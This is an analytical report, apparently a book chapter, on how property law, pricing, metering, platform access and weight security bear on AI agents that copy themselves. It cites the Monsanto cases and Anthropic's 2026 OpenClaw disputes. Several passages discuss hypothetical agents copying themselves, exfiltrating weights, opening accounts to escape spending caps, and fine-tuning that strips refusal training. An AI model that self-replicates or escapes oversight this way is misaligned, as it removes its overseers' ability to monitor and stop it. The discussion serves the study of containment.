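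Encouraging makers to build is a weaker reason for returning a lost AI system to its maker when nobody can trace the system to them. Suppose a system is worth $100 to its maker and costs $91 to build. A maker who expects a 10 percent chance of losing it values it at $90 and does not build it. A maker who never considered losing it builds it anyway, so the prospect of getting it back does not encourage them to build. Fagan would instead apply the rule of first possession, under which a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it. If the system is on a company's private server, that company gets it. If it is running in a public cloud, it goes to the first person who takes control by gaining decrypted access. The cloud host has no special claim, since it did nothing to attract the system and doesn't control it. Governments or charities could pay bounties for systems that are harmful or not worth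 the cost of catching.

Capturing a self-copying agent differs from catching an elk, because someone who decrypts one copy may leave a thousand others running, each of which could go to a different captor. First possession also rewards people for putting the captured system to work, when the public may want it switched off. Fagan's bounty could pay for elimination as well as capture, which suits a dangerous agent better. But it would have to pay per copy or for proof that no copies remained, and nobody yet has a way to prove that. The plan also depends on letting private hunters break into cloud accounts, which Fagan acknowledges current law forbids.

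### Patented seeds

Owning a copy does not always include the right to make another. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that Vernon Bowman, a farmer who had bought patented soybeans from a grain elevator, could not plant them to grow more without Monsanto's permission.

Bowman bought licensed seed for his main crop each year and kept to the licence. He used the elevator beans for a second, riskier crop late in the season, for which he did not want to pay full price for seed. He knew most farmers nearby grew Monsanto's soybeans, which meant many of the elevator beans would survive its weedkiller.

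His defence rested on a rule called patent exhaustion. Once a patent holder has sold an item, or allowed someone else to sell it, the buyer may use it or resell it without further permission. Monsanto allowed farmers to sell their harvest to grain elevators, so Bowman argued that its rights had ended with that sale. The justices agreed that he could eat the beans, feed them to animals or resell them. But they ruled unanimously that exhaustion covers only the particular item sold, and that he had made new beans by planting the ones he bought.

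In Bowman v. Monsanto (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that a farmer who buys patented seeds may not reproduce them without the patent holder's permission, but it limited the ruling to the case before it. It left open cases where a product copies itself outside the buyer's control, or where copying is a necessary but incidental step in using the product for something else. As an example of the second, it cited copyright law, which lets the owner of a program make the copy that a computer needs to run it. Running an AI model likewise involves copying its weights from a disk into a chip's memory. An agent that duplicates itself to finish a job faster is harder to place, because the extra copies help with the work but the job could usually be done without them.

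Bowman had signed no agreement covering the soybeans he bought from a grain elevator, but Monsanto still won because a patent binds even people who never agreed to it. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, an AI developer has no comparable right in its weights. It may hold patents on particular training methods or ways of running a model, but those do not necessarily cover the weights themselves. Someone who has signed no contract can therefore face more legal risk for planting patented soybeans than for running a stray copy of a model.

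### Seeds that could not be saved

Patents still left Monsanto with the work of finding farmers who saved seed and taking them to court. A seed that could not reproduce would remove the need. In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company, received a patent on a way to make one. The method put three working parts into the plant:

1. A gene for a toxin that kills the embryo late in the seed's development, with a piece of DNA in front of it that keeps it switched off.
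2. A gene for an enzyme that can cut out the blocking piece.
3. A gene for a protein that stops the plant from making the enzyme.

The company could breed the plants normally as long as the third part's protein stopped them from making the enzyme. Before selling the seed, the company would soak it in an antibiotic that disabled this protein. The plant would then make the enzyme, which would remove the block and leave the toxin gene ready to act. The farmer's crop would grow and yield normally, but its seeds would not sprout.

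Supporters said this would protect investment in new varieties and encourage companies to improve crops, such as wheat, whose seed farmers commonly save. They also said it would help contain modified genes, which would be less likely to persist in the wild or spread to other fields if the plants could not produce living seed.

Opponents saw the technology as a way to make farmers buy seed every year. The campaign group RAFI named it "Terminator" technology and argued that it threatened more than a billion people in poor countries who depended on saved seed. Critics also doubted the containment, because the treatment had to work in every seed, and pollen from the plants might kill part of a neighbour's crop.

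In October 1999 Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised not to sell sterile seeds. The following year the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against field trials until there was enough evidence about the risks, and India and Brazil later banned the technology. Monsanto bought Delta and Pine Land in 2007, but sterile seeds never reached the market.

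Here the vendor had a commercial reason to contain its self-copying product, but the safeguard was still not introduced. The public had reason to distrust a safety argument from the company that would profit from the safeguard. AI vendors that describe limits on copying as safety measures can expect the same suspicion, whether or not the measures work.

The analogy with AI fails in several ways. Monsanto had to supply farmers with the seed itself, whereas a developer can keep its model's weights and sell only the outputs. The booking firm's copied harness already resembles a sterile seed, because it does nothing without a working key. Soybeans also need a season to multiply and a farmer to plant them, while a capable agent could copy itself within minutes and might find its own computer to run on.

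Open-weight models are also easier to alter than sterile seeds, because anyone who holds a model's weights can change them, while a farmer could not easily remove the toxin gene from a seed. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3 percent of a model's weights was enough to disable its safety training. A developer could train an open-weight model to refuse to copy itself, but anyone who downloaded it could probably train the refusal out.

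## Metering and the price of extra agents

A vendor that hosts its own model can let customers run as many agents as they like and charge for them. Whether it wants them to run more agents or fewer depends on how it charges. A flat plan has one monthly fee regardless of use, while a metered plan charges for use, measured in units such as tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), credits or tasks.

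Let *F* be the monthly fee, *c* the vendor's cost of serving a million tokens, *p* the metered price of a million tokens, and *q* the number of millions that a customer uses in a month. The vendor's profit from that customer is:

- *F* − *cq* on the flat plan;
- (*p* − *c*)*q* on the meter.

Suppose the flat plan costs $200, and a million tokens cost the vendor $2 to serve and sell for $5 on the meter.

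| Tokens used in a month | Profit on the flat plan | Profit on the meter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $160 | $60 |
| 40 million | $120 | $120 |
| 100 million | $0 | $300 |
| 600 million | −$1,000 | $1,800 |

A person who types requests all month might use 40 million tokens, which earns the vendor a $120 profit on either the flat plan or the meter. An agent that runs day and night with several sub-agents might use 600 million tokens, and the vendor would lose $1,000 on the flat plan or earn $1,800 on the meter. If the agent starts one more sub-agent that uses another 50 million tokens, the vendor loses another $100 on the flat plan or earns another $150 on the meter. The vendor might therefore restrict sub-agents for subscribers and advertise them to metered customers.

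### Why agents use so many tokens

Token use grows quickly because the harness resends a job's whole history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a job of 100 steps sends about 10 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. Developers reduce the cost through prompt caching, which stores text the model has already processed and reuses the result. This works only if the harness sends the earlier text unchanged. A harness that puts the current time at the top of every request makes the developer process everything again. Two harnesses can therefore send the same number of tokens but cost the vendor very different amounts, and on a flat plan the vendor absorbs the difference.

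Few flat-rate plans are unlimited. Anthropic's paid plans have a weekly limit, and most also have a five-hour limit. Dubey (2026) explains in *Claude Code Usage Limits* that a subscriber's parallel agents all draw on one allowance, so extra agents mostly use it up sooner.

A limit caps the vendor's loss on each subscriber, but the vendor can still lose money if too many people reach it. Suppose the $200 plan stops at 150 million tokens. A subscriber who uses the full allowance loses the vendor $100, while one who uses 40 million earns it $120. With ten subscribers, the vendor earns $980 if one of them uses everything and $100 if five do, but loses $120 if six do. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* argues that this happened to Anthropic, because its plans made sense only while most subscribers used a small part of what they had paid for, and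 people with agents use far more.

### When computing power is scarce

A vendor that is short of chips may not want even a metered agent. Suppose it can serve only another 600 million tokens this month. Selling them all to the metered agent would earn it $1,800. But if thirty people are waiting for a $200 plan and would use 20 million tokens each, serving them instead would earn it $160 each, or $4,800 in total. The vendor would do better to turn the agent away, even though the agent's owner is willing to pay for every token.

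If the best other use of the chips earns *m* per million tokens, the agent is worth serving only when *p* − *c* is greater than *m*. Here *m* is $8, so the vendor would have to raise the metered price from $5 to $10 for the agent to be worth as much as the thirty subscribers. A chip shortage can therefore give a vendor a reason to limit agents under any pricing scheme, but only until the vendor gets more chips.

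### Anthropic and OpenClaw

Anthropic charges subscribers a flat fee of up to $200 a month for its own apps, including its coding agent, Claude Code, and charges API customers by the token. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quotes a programmer who said that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices.

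Makers of other harnesses found a way to offer their users the cheaper rate. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, signed in with the user's subscription and sent Anthropic's servers the same identifying details as Claude Code. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking such requests. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that unauthorised harnesses caused bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic could not diagnose. The company's filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and it began restoring them. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the blocks "a paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code", according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline of the dispute. In February Anthropic added the restriction to its consumer terms.

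The next dispute concerned OpenClaw, a framework whose agents can run continuously. On 4 April Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions and said it would do the same for other outside harnesses. Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid by use, either with an API key or through a new charge called "extra usage". Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's fee and offered discounts of up to 30 percent on usage bought in advance. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". He added that capacity was limited and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and API.

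An OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens in a day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Those figures are API prices, which probably include a profit margin, and the plans' usage limits would have stopped an agent from running at that rate all month. Even so, if serving costs were two fifths of the price, as in the earlier example, a $1,000 day would have cost $400 to serve, twice the monthly fee for the top plan.

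Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into a closed harness and then locking out open source. He had joined OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, in February. He said he and the investor Dave Morin asked Anthropic for gentler terms and got only a week's delay. Claude Code stayed in the flat-rate plans throughout.

Anthropic eased its restrictions after it obtained more computing power. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reports that on 6 May Anthropic announced a deal to use all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, and that it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for Pro and Max subscribers the same day. A week later it said that subscribers could use outside harnesses again, but only with a separate monthly credit. For individuals, the credit would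 be worth $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan, and would buy tokens at API prices. Unused credit would expire at the end of the month. If the credit ran out, the agent would stop unless the subscriber had agreed to pay for more.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) attributes the change partly to caching. Anthropic had designed its own tools to reuse as much processed text as possible, but outside harnesses often didn't, and Cherny said this made them hard to support sustainably. With a separate credit, a wasteful harness would use up its owner's money instead of Anthropic's. Developers disliked the change. Theo Browne, who makes a coding tool that relied on Claude subscriptions, told users of such tools that it would cut their usage by a factor of 25.

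The new credit was due to start on 15 June, but Anthropic paused the plan that day. Its notice, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, said that third-party apps would still draw on subscription limits for now. *Anthropic hits pause on Claude Agent SDK billing change for now* described the pause as probably temporary.

### What subscribers may do now

The current rules depend on how the agent connects. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page, as of November 2026, bars outside developers from offering Claude sign-in in their own apps or sending requests through their users' plans. They should use API keys instead. But a subscriber may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, and OpenClaw can pass its requests through that copy. OpenClaw's *OAuth* guide reports that Anthropic staff have said this is allowed again, though it still recommends an API key for serious use.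 In July, a programmer who tried a different harness, Pi, saw a warning that its requests would be billed by the token, as described in Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026).

Since October, some plans have included API credits on top of the usual allowance. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* page lists $100 of credits a month with the $100 Max plan and $200 with the $200 Ultra plan. Subscribers spend these credits through an API key, so they can try building their own agents without using up the allowance for Anthropic's apps.

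### Cost or competition

Evidence supports both explanations of Anthropic's conduct. The company raised its limits as soon as it had more chips, which fits the shortage it described. The May plan would also have metered some of Anthropic's own tools when they ran unattended, including a Claude Code command for automated jobs. If the company had wanted only to favour its own products, it could have exempted those tools.

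The May plan would also have charged people differently depending on whose app they used. Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users that running Claude Code inside the editor would draw on the new credit. A programmer would have paid by the token for a request typed in Zed but stayed on the flat plan for the same request typed in Anthropic's app. Poor caching probably doesn't explain the difference, since Zed was running Anthropic's own Claude Code. The critics' accusation is more convincing here than for OpenClaw, whose agents could run all night.

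In October Anthropic itself was selling a background agent, Claude Duet, on a flat plan. Duet checks a subscriber's connected accounts every few hours, drafts replies and continues unfinished work. EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026) reports that each check counts against the plan's normal allowance and that more frequent checks use it up faster. Anthropic evidently does not object to background agents on flat plans when it controls how they work and how much they use.

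Usage limits have also caused Anthropic legal trouble. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US judge dismissed some claims over the company's advertising of "5x or 20x more usage" on the Max plan but let key ones proceed. The ruling does not settle whether the advertising was misleading, but it suggests one reason a vendor might prefer metered pricing, since a customer who buys a million tokens knows how much they are getting.

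### Google's suspensions and OpenAI's offers

Google restricted OpenClaw in February, two months before Anthropic ended subscription coverage for it. Google suspended access for some subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding product. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users* reports that Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service. Analytics Insight's *Google Takes Action Against Antigravity Users Amid OpenClaw Concerns* quotes another statement, in which Mohan said these users had "overwhelmed our compute" and that capacity was limited.

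"Malicious" is a strong word for what seems to have been heavy use of a cheap plan. The programmer who blogs as DeepakNess quotes Google's advice to get an API key for using an outside coding agent with its Gemini models, so Google was willing to serve the same agents at a different price. Reports of the penalties differ. OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that some people lost access to their wider Google accounts, whereas Mohan said Google had blocked only Antigravity. On Google's developer forum, a reply to *Appeal for Account / API Access Suspension (Unintentional ToS Violation)* later said that the company was automatically restoring all the affected accounts.

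OpenAI saw a chance to win customers. In January, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, said the project would work with OpenAI to let people use subscriptions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside OpenCode. When Anthropic announced its credit meter in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two free months of Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. OpenClaw's guide still lists sign-in with an OpenAI subscription as explicitly supported.

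An offer like this can make sense even if the vendor loses money on each agent at first. Two free months for the agent in the earlier example would cost the vendor $2,400. The vendor would recover this in about six weeks if the customer then switched to metered pricing and kept using 600 million tokens a month, but it would recover nothing if the customer left. Axios expects all AI companies to move away from unlimited use eventually because they face the same costs. Until then, a vendor that restricts agents risks losing its heaviest users to a competitor that is still paying to attract them.

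### How business software firms charge

Business software firms have traditionally sold seats, which are licences for individual employees. An employee who directs an agent through thousands of tasks needs one seat, the same as a colleague who doesn't use agents. Many firms now charge for metered use on top of the seat. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software*, describes how Microsoft, Salesforce and Atlassian do this.

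| Firm | Charge per employee | Charge for agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Credits |
| Salesforce | One of several options | Credits for each action, or a price per conversation |
| Atlassian | Yes | AI credits, steps in automated workflows, and some resolved customer requests |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calls the firm's approach "seats plus consumption". Customers can buy its Copilot Credits in advance or pay as they go, according to The Licensing Guide's *We Bought Copilot. What Are We Paying For Now?* (2026). Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, gives most of its paying cloud customers an allowance and charges for anything beyond it. It set 3 December 2026 as the start date for most of its new limits and charges. Anthropic now charges large companies in a similar way. In August, ChangeRadar's price tracker, *Claude · Anthropic*, listed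 the Enterprise plan at $20 a seat plus all usage at API rates.

None of these schemes charges per agent. In November 2025, The Licensing Guide announced a webinar on leaked news that Microsoft would introduce per-agent licences, but its December 2026 account of Microsoft's prices describes seats and credits instead.

A fee per agent would match the vendor's costs poorly. One agent that takes 100 steps sends about 10 million tokens, as calculated above. Ten sub-agents that take ten steps each send only about 1.1 million in total, because none has a long history to repeat, though each also needs its own instructions. The fee would encourage customers to give all the work to one agent, which can cost the vendor more to serve. The vendor and customer would also have to agree on what counts as one agent. However, the vendor would have to keep a list of its customers' agents, which would help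 anyone trying to find a stray agent.

Charging for results gives the vendor a reason to limit agents again. Atlassian charges for its customer service agent only when the agent resolves a request. Suppose the vendor earns $1 per resolved request, and a request normally takes 100,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents to serve. If the agent calls in several sub-agents and uses 600,000 tokens, the cost rises to $1.20 and the vendor loses money. The vendor therefore wants the agent to finish quickly with little help. This discourages waste, but an agent that closes a request by a harmful shortcut is just as profitable as one that solves the customer's problem. Nordqvist notes that a closed request does not always mean a satisfied customer.

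### What meters do for safety

A vendor has to count usage to bill for it, so metering produces a record. If the booking firm's agent starts fifty sub-agents overnight, the firm's account will show a jump in usage, and someone can trace the requests to the key that made them. Anthropic's rules for companies that run Claude Code on behalf of others require each end user to sign in with their own key or subscription and receive the bill directly, so the company in the middle cannot buy usage in bulk and pass it on. Anthropic has good commercial reasons for this rule, but it would also help an investigator find the person behind an agent.

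A spending cap can stop an agent even when nobody is looking at the record. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, requests stop when the included credits run out, unless the customer has bought more or turned on automatic top-ups. If the booking firm gives an agent $500 at $5 per million tokens, the agent and its sub-agents stop after a combined 100 million tokens. Ten sub-agents that each use a million tokens an hour would reach the cap in ten hours.

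A vendor that charges by usage loses revenue whenever a cap stops a paying customer's agent. Atlassian alerts administrators at 80 percent and 100 percent of an allowance, but it leaves extra usage on by default and bills for it afterwards, so an administrator has to choose to cap it or turn it off. The customer has a stronger reason than the vendor to limit usage. Axios reports that ServiceNow and Uber had used up their full-year AI token budgets by May. Metering thus moves much of the motive to restrict agents from the vendor to the customer, who knows what the work is worth but has no financial reason to worry about harm to third parties.

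A cap also limits only how much an agent does. Copying a file of passwords to another server might take 100,000 tokens, which cost 50 cents in the example. A budget large enough for useful work would cover that, and nobody would notice the charge. An agent that can open its own account may escape the cap altogether.

The 2026 disputes were mostly about price rather than autonomy. Neither Anthropic nor Google objected to agents running all night if someone paid API prices. A customer who paid more could run an agent longer and with more sub-agents than a hobbyist on a $20 plan, even if the hobbyist's agent only sorted email. A vendor worried about safety would instead look at what the agents were doing and which systems they could reach.

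Higher prices can also lead users to run agents that the vendor can't monitor. After the April cut-off, Axios found that some OpenClaw users were exploring models that run on their own computers. Users who run local models pay for hardware and electricity but not tokens, and they can start more agents without a vendor counting them, capping them or cancelling their keys.

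## Lock-in and the portability of agents

A customer who dislikes a vendor's prices or limits can move to another vendor, but moving takes work. The switching cost is everything the customer has to spend, in money, time and disruption, to change suppliers. Suppose a rival offers the booking firm an equally good agent for $600 a month, and moving would take $2,400 worth of engineers' time. If the firm plans a year ahead, the move adds $200 a month to the rival's price. The current vendor can therefore charge up to $800 before the firm gains by leaving. In general, a customer who expects to use an agent for *T* months will stay as long as

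*p* ≤ *r* + *s*/*T*,

where *p* is the current vendor's monthly price, *r* is the rival's price and *s* is the switching cost.

The vendor may already have spent some of that extra $200 on a discount to win the customer. A rival can also cover part of the cost of moving, as OpenAI did by offering two free months of Codex. If the booking firm got two free months, the most its current vendor could charge would fall to $700.

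### What an agent would have to take with it

After a year of fixing bugs, the booking firm's agent relies on much more than a model.

| What the agent relies on | Why it is hard to move | Danger if the agent moves it unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past work | The vendor may store it in its own format or not offer an export | Unfinished plans continue where nobody is looking |
| Tool connections | Engineers may have built them for one harness | A copy can act on the same systems |
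| Credentials, such as passwords and keys | Someone has to approve new ones | A copy can spend money and open files in the firm's name |
| Tuned prompts | Wording that suits one model may not suit another | Little, on their own |
| Logs | They may exist only in the vendor's system | Customers' private data leaves the firm |

Memory may become the strongest of these ties. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) predicts that an agent that has learned about its user for years will serve them much better than a new one, which makes it hard to leave. The paper notes that ChatGPT could already refer to all of a user's past conversations. Tool connections, meanwhile, are getting easier to move, because shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol let one connection work with several vendors' agents.

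A capable agent could do most of the work of moving to another vendor itself. It might export its notes, rewrite its prompts for the new model and test the result on old jobs in an afternoon. If that cut the booking firm's switching cost from $2,400 to $120, the most its vendor could charge would fall from $800 to $610 a month. A vendor with 1,000 such customers could lose up to $190,000 a month even if every customer stayed. It therefore has a reason to stop agents from copying their harness and memory elsewhere, even if somebody pays for every request the copies make. A new vendor with few customers would instead gain from a tool that brings agents over from its competitors.

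A vendor can stop agents from copying themselves without making it hard for customers to leave. It could export everything when the customer asks and still prevent the agent from starting an export on its own. Credentials need not move, since the customer can issue new keys to the new agent and cancel the old ones. A vendor that also blocks exports requested by the customer is probably protecting its revenue.

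### Amazon and outside shopping agents

Platforms such as online shops and messaging services often aim instead to keep other firms' agents out. A shop does not sell those agents, so it loses nothing when they multiply elsewhere, but an agent that shops for someone can compare prices across sites and ignore advertisements. PYMNTS's *Amazon Positions Alexa for Shopping to Counter Third-Party Agents* (2026) describes such agents as a possible threat to Amazon's position as the first place people go to shop and as a place to advertise.

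In August 2025 Amazon found that Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, was operating in its store. Comet has an optional agent that can find and buy things through the user's account. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and said that agents must act openly in its store. Perplexity had declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November, citing risks to customers' data. Reuters' *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity had already accused Amazon of using its dominance to stifle competition.

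A federal judge in California barred the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's store in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the shopper's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the browser contacts Amazon. The appeals judges concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continued in the lower court without the ban.

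The ruling is narrow. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) points out that the ruling leaves open claims based on contract and other laws, and advises agent companies not to connect their own servers directly to other firms' websites. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, adds that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service.

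By the end of October Amazon had blocked another outside agent, Meta's Muse. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's own shopping assistant had more than 400 million users in a year, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called outside agents "still not great, nor more convenient". On 17 November Jassy said Amazon might yet let them place orders, according to the Chinese news report *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (IT之家, 2026). Its headline gives the condition that users have a good experience.

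Amazon is more welcoming to agents that work for its sellers. Since March 2026 its rules have required these agents to identify themselves and to stop if Amazon asks, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*, whose title overstates the change. In September Amazon released a plugin that lets sellers run their Amazon businesses from Anthropic's Claude (Bishop 2026, *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents*). The plugin connects to Amazon's Seller Assistant, which keeps a lasting memory of each seller's business, according to Westmoreland's *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (2026). Sellers can therefore change the agent they talk to, but the memory stays with Amazon.

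A seller's agent brings goods to Amazon, while a shopper's agent may take the shopper elsewhere. This probably explains much of the difference. Amazon also sends its own agent into other shops. Its "Buy For Me" feature lists their products in Amazon's app and buys them for the customer. MBI Deep Dives' *Incentives > Intelligence* notes that Amazon included those shops unless they emailed to opt out, and calls Amazon's position on agents "a little disingenuous".

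### Other shops and Slack

eBay bans "buy-for-me agents" in its user agreement. Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, treats this as the clearest case of shutting agents out and says most retailers have not followed eBay. A month after that article, Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools* (2026) reported that eBay planned its own AI. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, allows buying agents but requires a person to review the purchase. Google worked with Shopify, Etsy, Walmart and others to develop a shared standard for shopping agents.

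Some platforms restrict data rather than purchases. In May 2025 Salesforce changed the terms for Slack, its workplace messaging service, to stop outside firms from copying messages in bulk or using them to train language models. This ruled out agents that kept their own searchable copy of a company's conversations, even if the company wanted them to.

Rinehart discusses a proposal by Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas to give people a right to use their own agents on websites. The agent would have to work through the user's browser and credentials, act only on the user's instructions, identify itself and collect no more data than the task needs. Rinehart objects that the law would have to override private contracts before anyone has settled the technical standards. The proposal compares an agent to a human personal shopper, but one person can run many copies of an agent at once, and shops did not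 design their systems for that. This gives shops good reason to limit how many requests each customer can send, but less reason to ban a single agent that buys one pair of shoes.

### WhatsApp

On 15 October 2025 Meta announced rules that barred other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface through which businesses connect to WhatsApp. Ribera, the European Union's competition chief, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that until January people could use assistants such as ChatGPT or the smaller Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp. After that, only Meta's own assistant remained.

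The European Commission opened an investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which Ribera called "not economically sustainable for competitors" (quoted in Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. It said that competition in a young market could suffer lasting damage before the investigation ended (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). This was only the second order for interim measures under the EU's current competition rules.

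Meta replied that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get for free a service that many European firms pay for. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified keeping the assistants out. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta. The Commission has not yet made a final decision on whether Meta broke the law, and the order can last until June 2029 if the investigation takes that long.

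### Whether AI developers will replace their customers

Lock-in may expose customers to more than higher prices. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that AI developers could learn their business customers' trades and then compete with them. The booking firm's agent, for example, reads all the firm's code and every complaint from its hotels. A developer that could use this information would know a lot about building booking software.

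The argument is that a loop forms in which information from customers improves the developer's models and widens their lead over open-weight models. Customers then depend on the developer more and have less power to refuse when it asks for more information. Dinneen and Vagle think developers have a strong motive to do this, because their market valuations assume very fast growth, but say it is unclear whether any developer does so today.

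OpenAI and Anthropic both promise business customers not to train on their content without permission. Dinneen and Vagle consider the promises too vague. Anthropic defines outputs as responses to a customer's inputs, a definition that may leave out summaries Anthropic generates for itself. The promises also may not cover using customers' content to build tests or adjust a system's instructions. A customer could hardly detect a breach, because only the developer knows what it trained on. When Dinneen and Vagle wrote in August, Anthropic did not offer its Fable 5 model to organisations that required it to keep none of their data. Anthropic said it needed the data for safety work and did not train on it. Dinneen and Vagle treat the restriction as evidence that a developer with an unmatched model can change its terms.

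American law gives customers limited help. A firm that sues over trade secrets has to identify each secret, but much of the value may lie in thousands of ordinary prompts taken together. Antitrust law generally does not stop a powerful company from demanding data from its customers, and it treats the company's entry into a customer's market as an increase in competition.

Dinneen and Vagle concede several points that weaken their case. Much of what a business knows may never appear in its prompts. Customers can use private clouds or open-weight models, and competition between several leading developers would limit what any one of them could demand. A developer caught misusing customers' data would also lose their trust. If free models keep catching up within months, as Gertz and Kilcrease predict, the loop may never start. Even then, a developer could enter the booking software market without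 using anybody's data, because its agents write code cheaply. That would hurt the booking firm just as much, and a stronger privacy clause would not prevent it.

The argument is best read as a warning about incentives. It also suggests another reason for developers to keep agents on their own servers, since they learn nothing from an agent that runs elsewhere.

### What a closed environment does for safety

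A vendor that hosts an agent can keep records of its activity and shut it off. Perplexity has some of this control over Comet's agent, which works on the shopper's computer but depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Platforms can add a second set of controls. Amazon's rules require sellers' agents to identify themselves and stop when Amazon asks, which is close to what a safety researcher might ask for, whatever Amazon's motives.

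If a platform such as Amazon blocks every agent that identifies itself, an agent's maker has a reason to leave off the label. Amazon then finds it harder to tell a legitimate shopping agent from one that is testing stolen passwords. If Amazon instead admitted labelled agents at a limited speed, their makers would have a reason to label them, but Amazon would lose some advertising income.

A closed environment also concentrates power. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the companies that run people's agents could watch users more closely, steer their purchases and enforce company rules on them, with control ultimately in the hands of a few chief executives. They would prefer agents that are controlled only by their users and run on the users' own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. This would prevent the vendor from monitoring users through the agents, but also from shutting the agents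 down.

If most firms depend on the same two or three vendors, a fault at one can affect thousands of agents at once. An attacker who broke into that vendor's systems could misdirect those agents, and an outage or a decision to withdraw a model would stop them all. With many vendors, each failure would affect fewer customers, but an investigator looking for a stray agent would have to ask many more companies for their records.

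Outside testing is also harder when the vendor controls all access. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent will copy itself has to put it in situations where it might, using an account the vendor can close. The vendor may allow the test, but it has little commercial reason to help someone publish an embarrassing result. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking permission. A vendor could offer independent testers protected accounts without releasing its weights or making it easier for customers to leave.

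## Secret weights, theft and distillation

A developer that hosts its model can refuse requests, change the model or switch it off, but only while nobody else has the weights. The weights are also the developer's main commercial asset. A leading model takes far more chips to train than to run, so a thief who copies the weights avoids nearly all of the expense. A model that exfiltrated itself would have to copy the weights too. An agent that took only its harness and notes would still depend on the developer's servers.

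A developer that guards its weights against competitors therefore also guards them, to some extent, against the model. This overlap best supports the argument from profit, but it is only partial, because a human thief and an escaping model start with different access.

### RAND's security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the usual way of grading weight security in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and defines five security levels (SL), according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the levels roughly as follows.

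| Level | Whom the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
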